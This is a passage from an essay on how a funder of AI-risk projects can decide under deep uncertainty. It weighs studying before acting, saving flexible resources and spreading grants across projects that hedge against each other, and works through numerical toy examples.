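The funder might do better to learn more before she chooses. Suppose she could find out from a study whether governments are cautious or competitive. She would then run the campaign if they are cautious, for +10, and pay for the hotline if they are competitive, for +1. If the study costs nothing, doing it first is at least as good as every other option in both cases, so even the maximality rule favours it.

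But suppose the delay reduces the value of studying first by 2 units, because the public pays less attention to the campaign later or because a race starts before the hotline is ready. Studying first is now worth +8 or −1. It might be worse than running the campaign now, or even than doing nothing, so under the maximality rule she no longer prefers it. The case for learning is therefore strong when the study is quick, takes few resources, and answers the question that matters. A study of how governments react to warnings might meet these conditions, but a study of the far future probably wouldn't.

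Saving money and training people can also be useful when nobody knows which project is best, because others can use the money and skills later. Vinding recommends doing research to improve our estimates and building up flexible resources. He argues that our ignorance favours these strategies, since much of their value comes from letting us respond to considerations nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni says that people who think such cautious steps avoid arbitrary judgements should take them instead of working on the popular projects that rely on such judgements.

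DiGiovanni himself doubts that the steps are an exception. Trained researchers may join the companies that are racing to build AI, and a fund may pass to people with worse values or judgement than its founders. Research that clarifies the danger may also show others how to build more powerful AI. If these effects could outweigh the benefit of being better prepared, we don't know whether preparing is good overall. Vinding replies that large and uncertain side effects weaken the case for a strategy without destroying it. That is true if preferences come in degrees, but we still need some reason to think that the range of effects leans towards the good side.

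Waiting also has drawbacks. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, money saved for later may come too late to affect the important decisions. And people learn some things only by acting, as the agents in dan.pandori's simulations did.

Bracketing may give little weight to learning in any case. If a study's information and its side effects affect different people, the funder can count the information and leave out the side effects. But if both affect later generations, and it is unclear whether the study is good for them overall, she leaves those generations out, and so does not count the information's value to them.

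### Spreading bets

If two projects do well in opposite circumstances, a funder can pay for both. Suppose she has four equal grants and spends one on the campaign and three on hotlines between different pairs of governments. If governments are cautious, the campaign gains 10 and the hotlines lose 3, for a total of +7. If they are competitive, the campaign loses 2 and the hotlines gain 3, for a total of +1. Together the projects do good in both cases, though each alone might do harm. Unlike the plan with two coins, this doesn't require her to carry out a project that looks doubtful after the toss.

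Combining projects like this is the most direct way to deal with side effects without assuming that they cancel, because the funder makes them partly cancel. MichaelStJules has similarly argued that a set of projects can be better than doing nothing on every worldview even if no single project is. The protection is expensive, since in a cautious world the campaign alone would have earned her +10 at a quarter of the price. It also depends on the right proportions. With one campaign and one hotline, she would still lose 1 if governments were competitive.

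She must also know what the projects' side effects depend on, and that they respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose there is a third possibility she hasn't thought of, in which governments distrust any private group that interferes in AI policy. The campaign might then be worth −2 and each hotline −1, so her four grants would do 5 units of harm. A funder can choose one project to offset a danger in another, such as a race, only if she has identified that danger.
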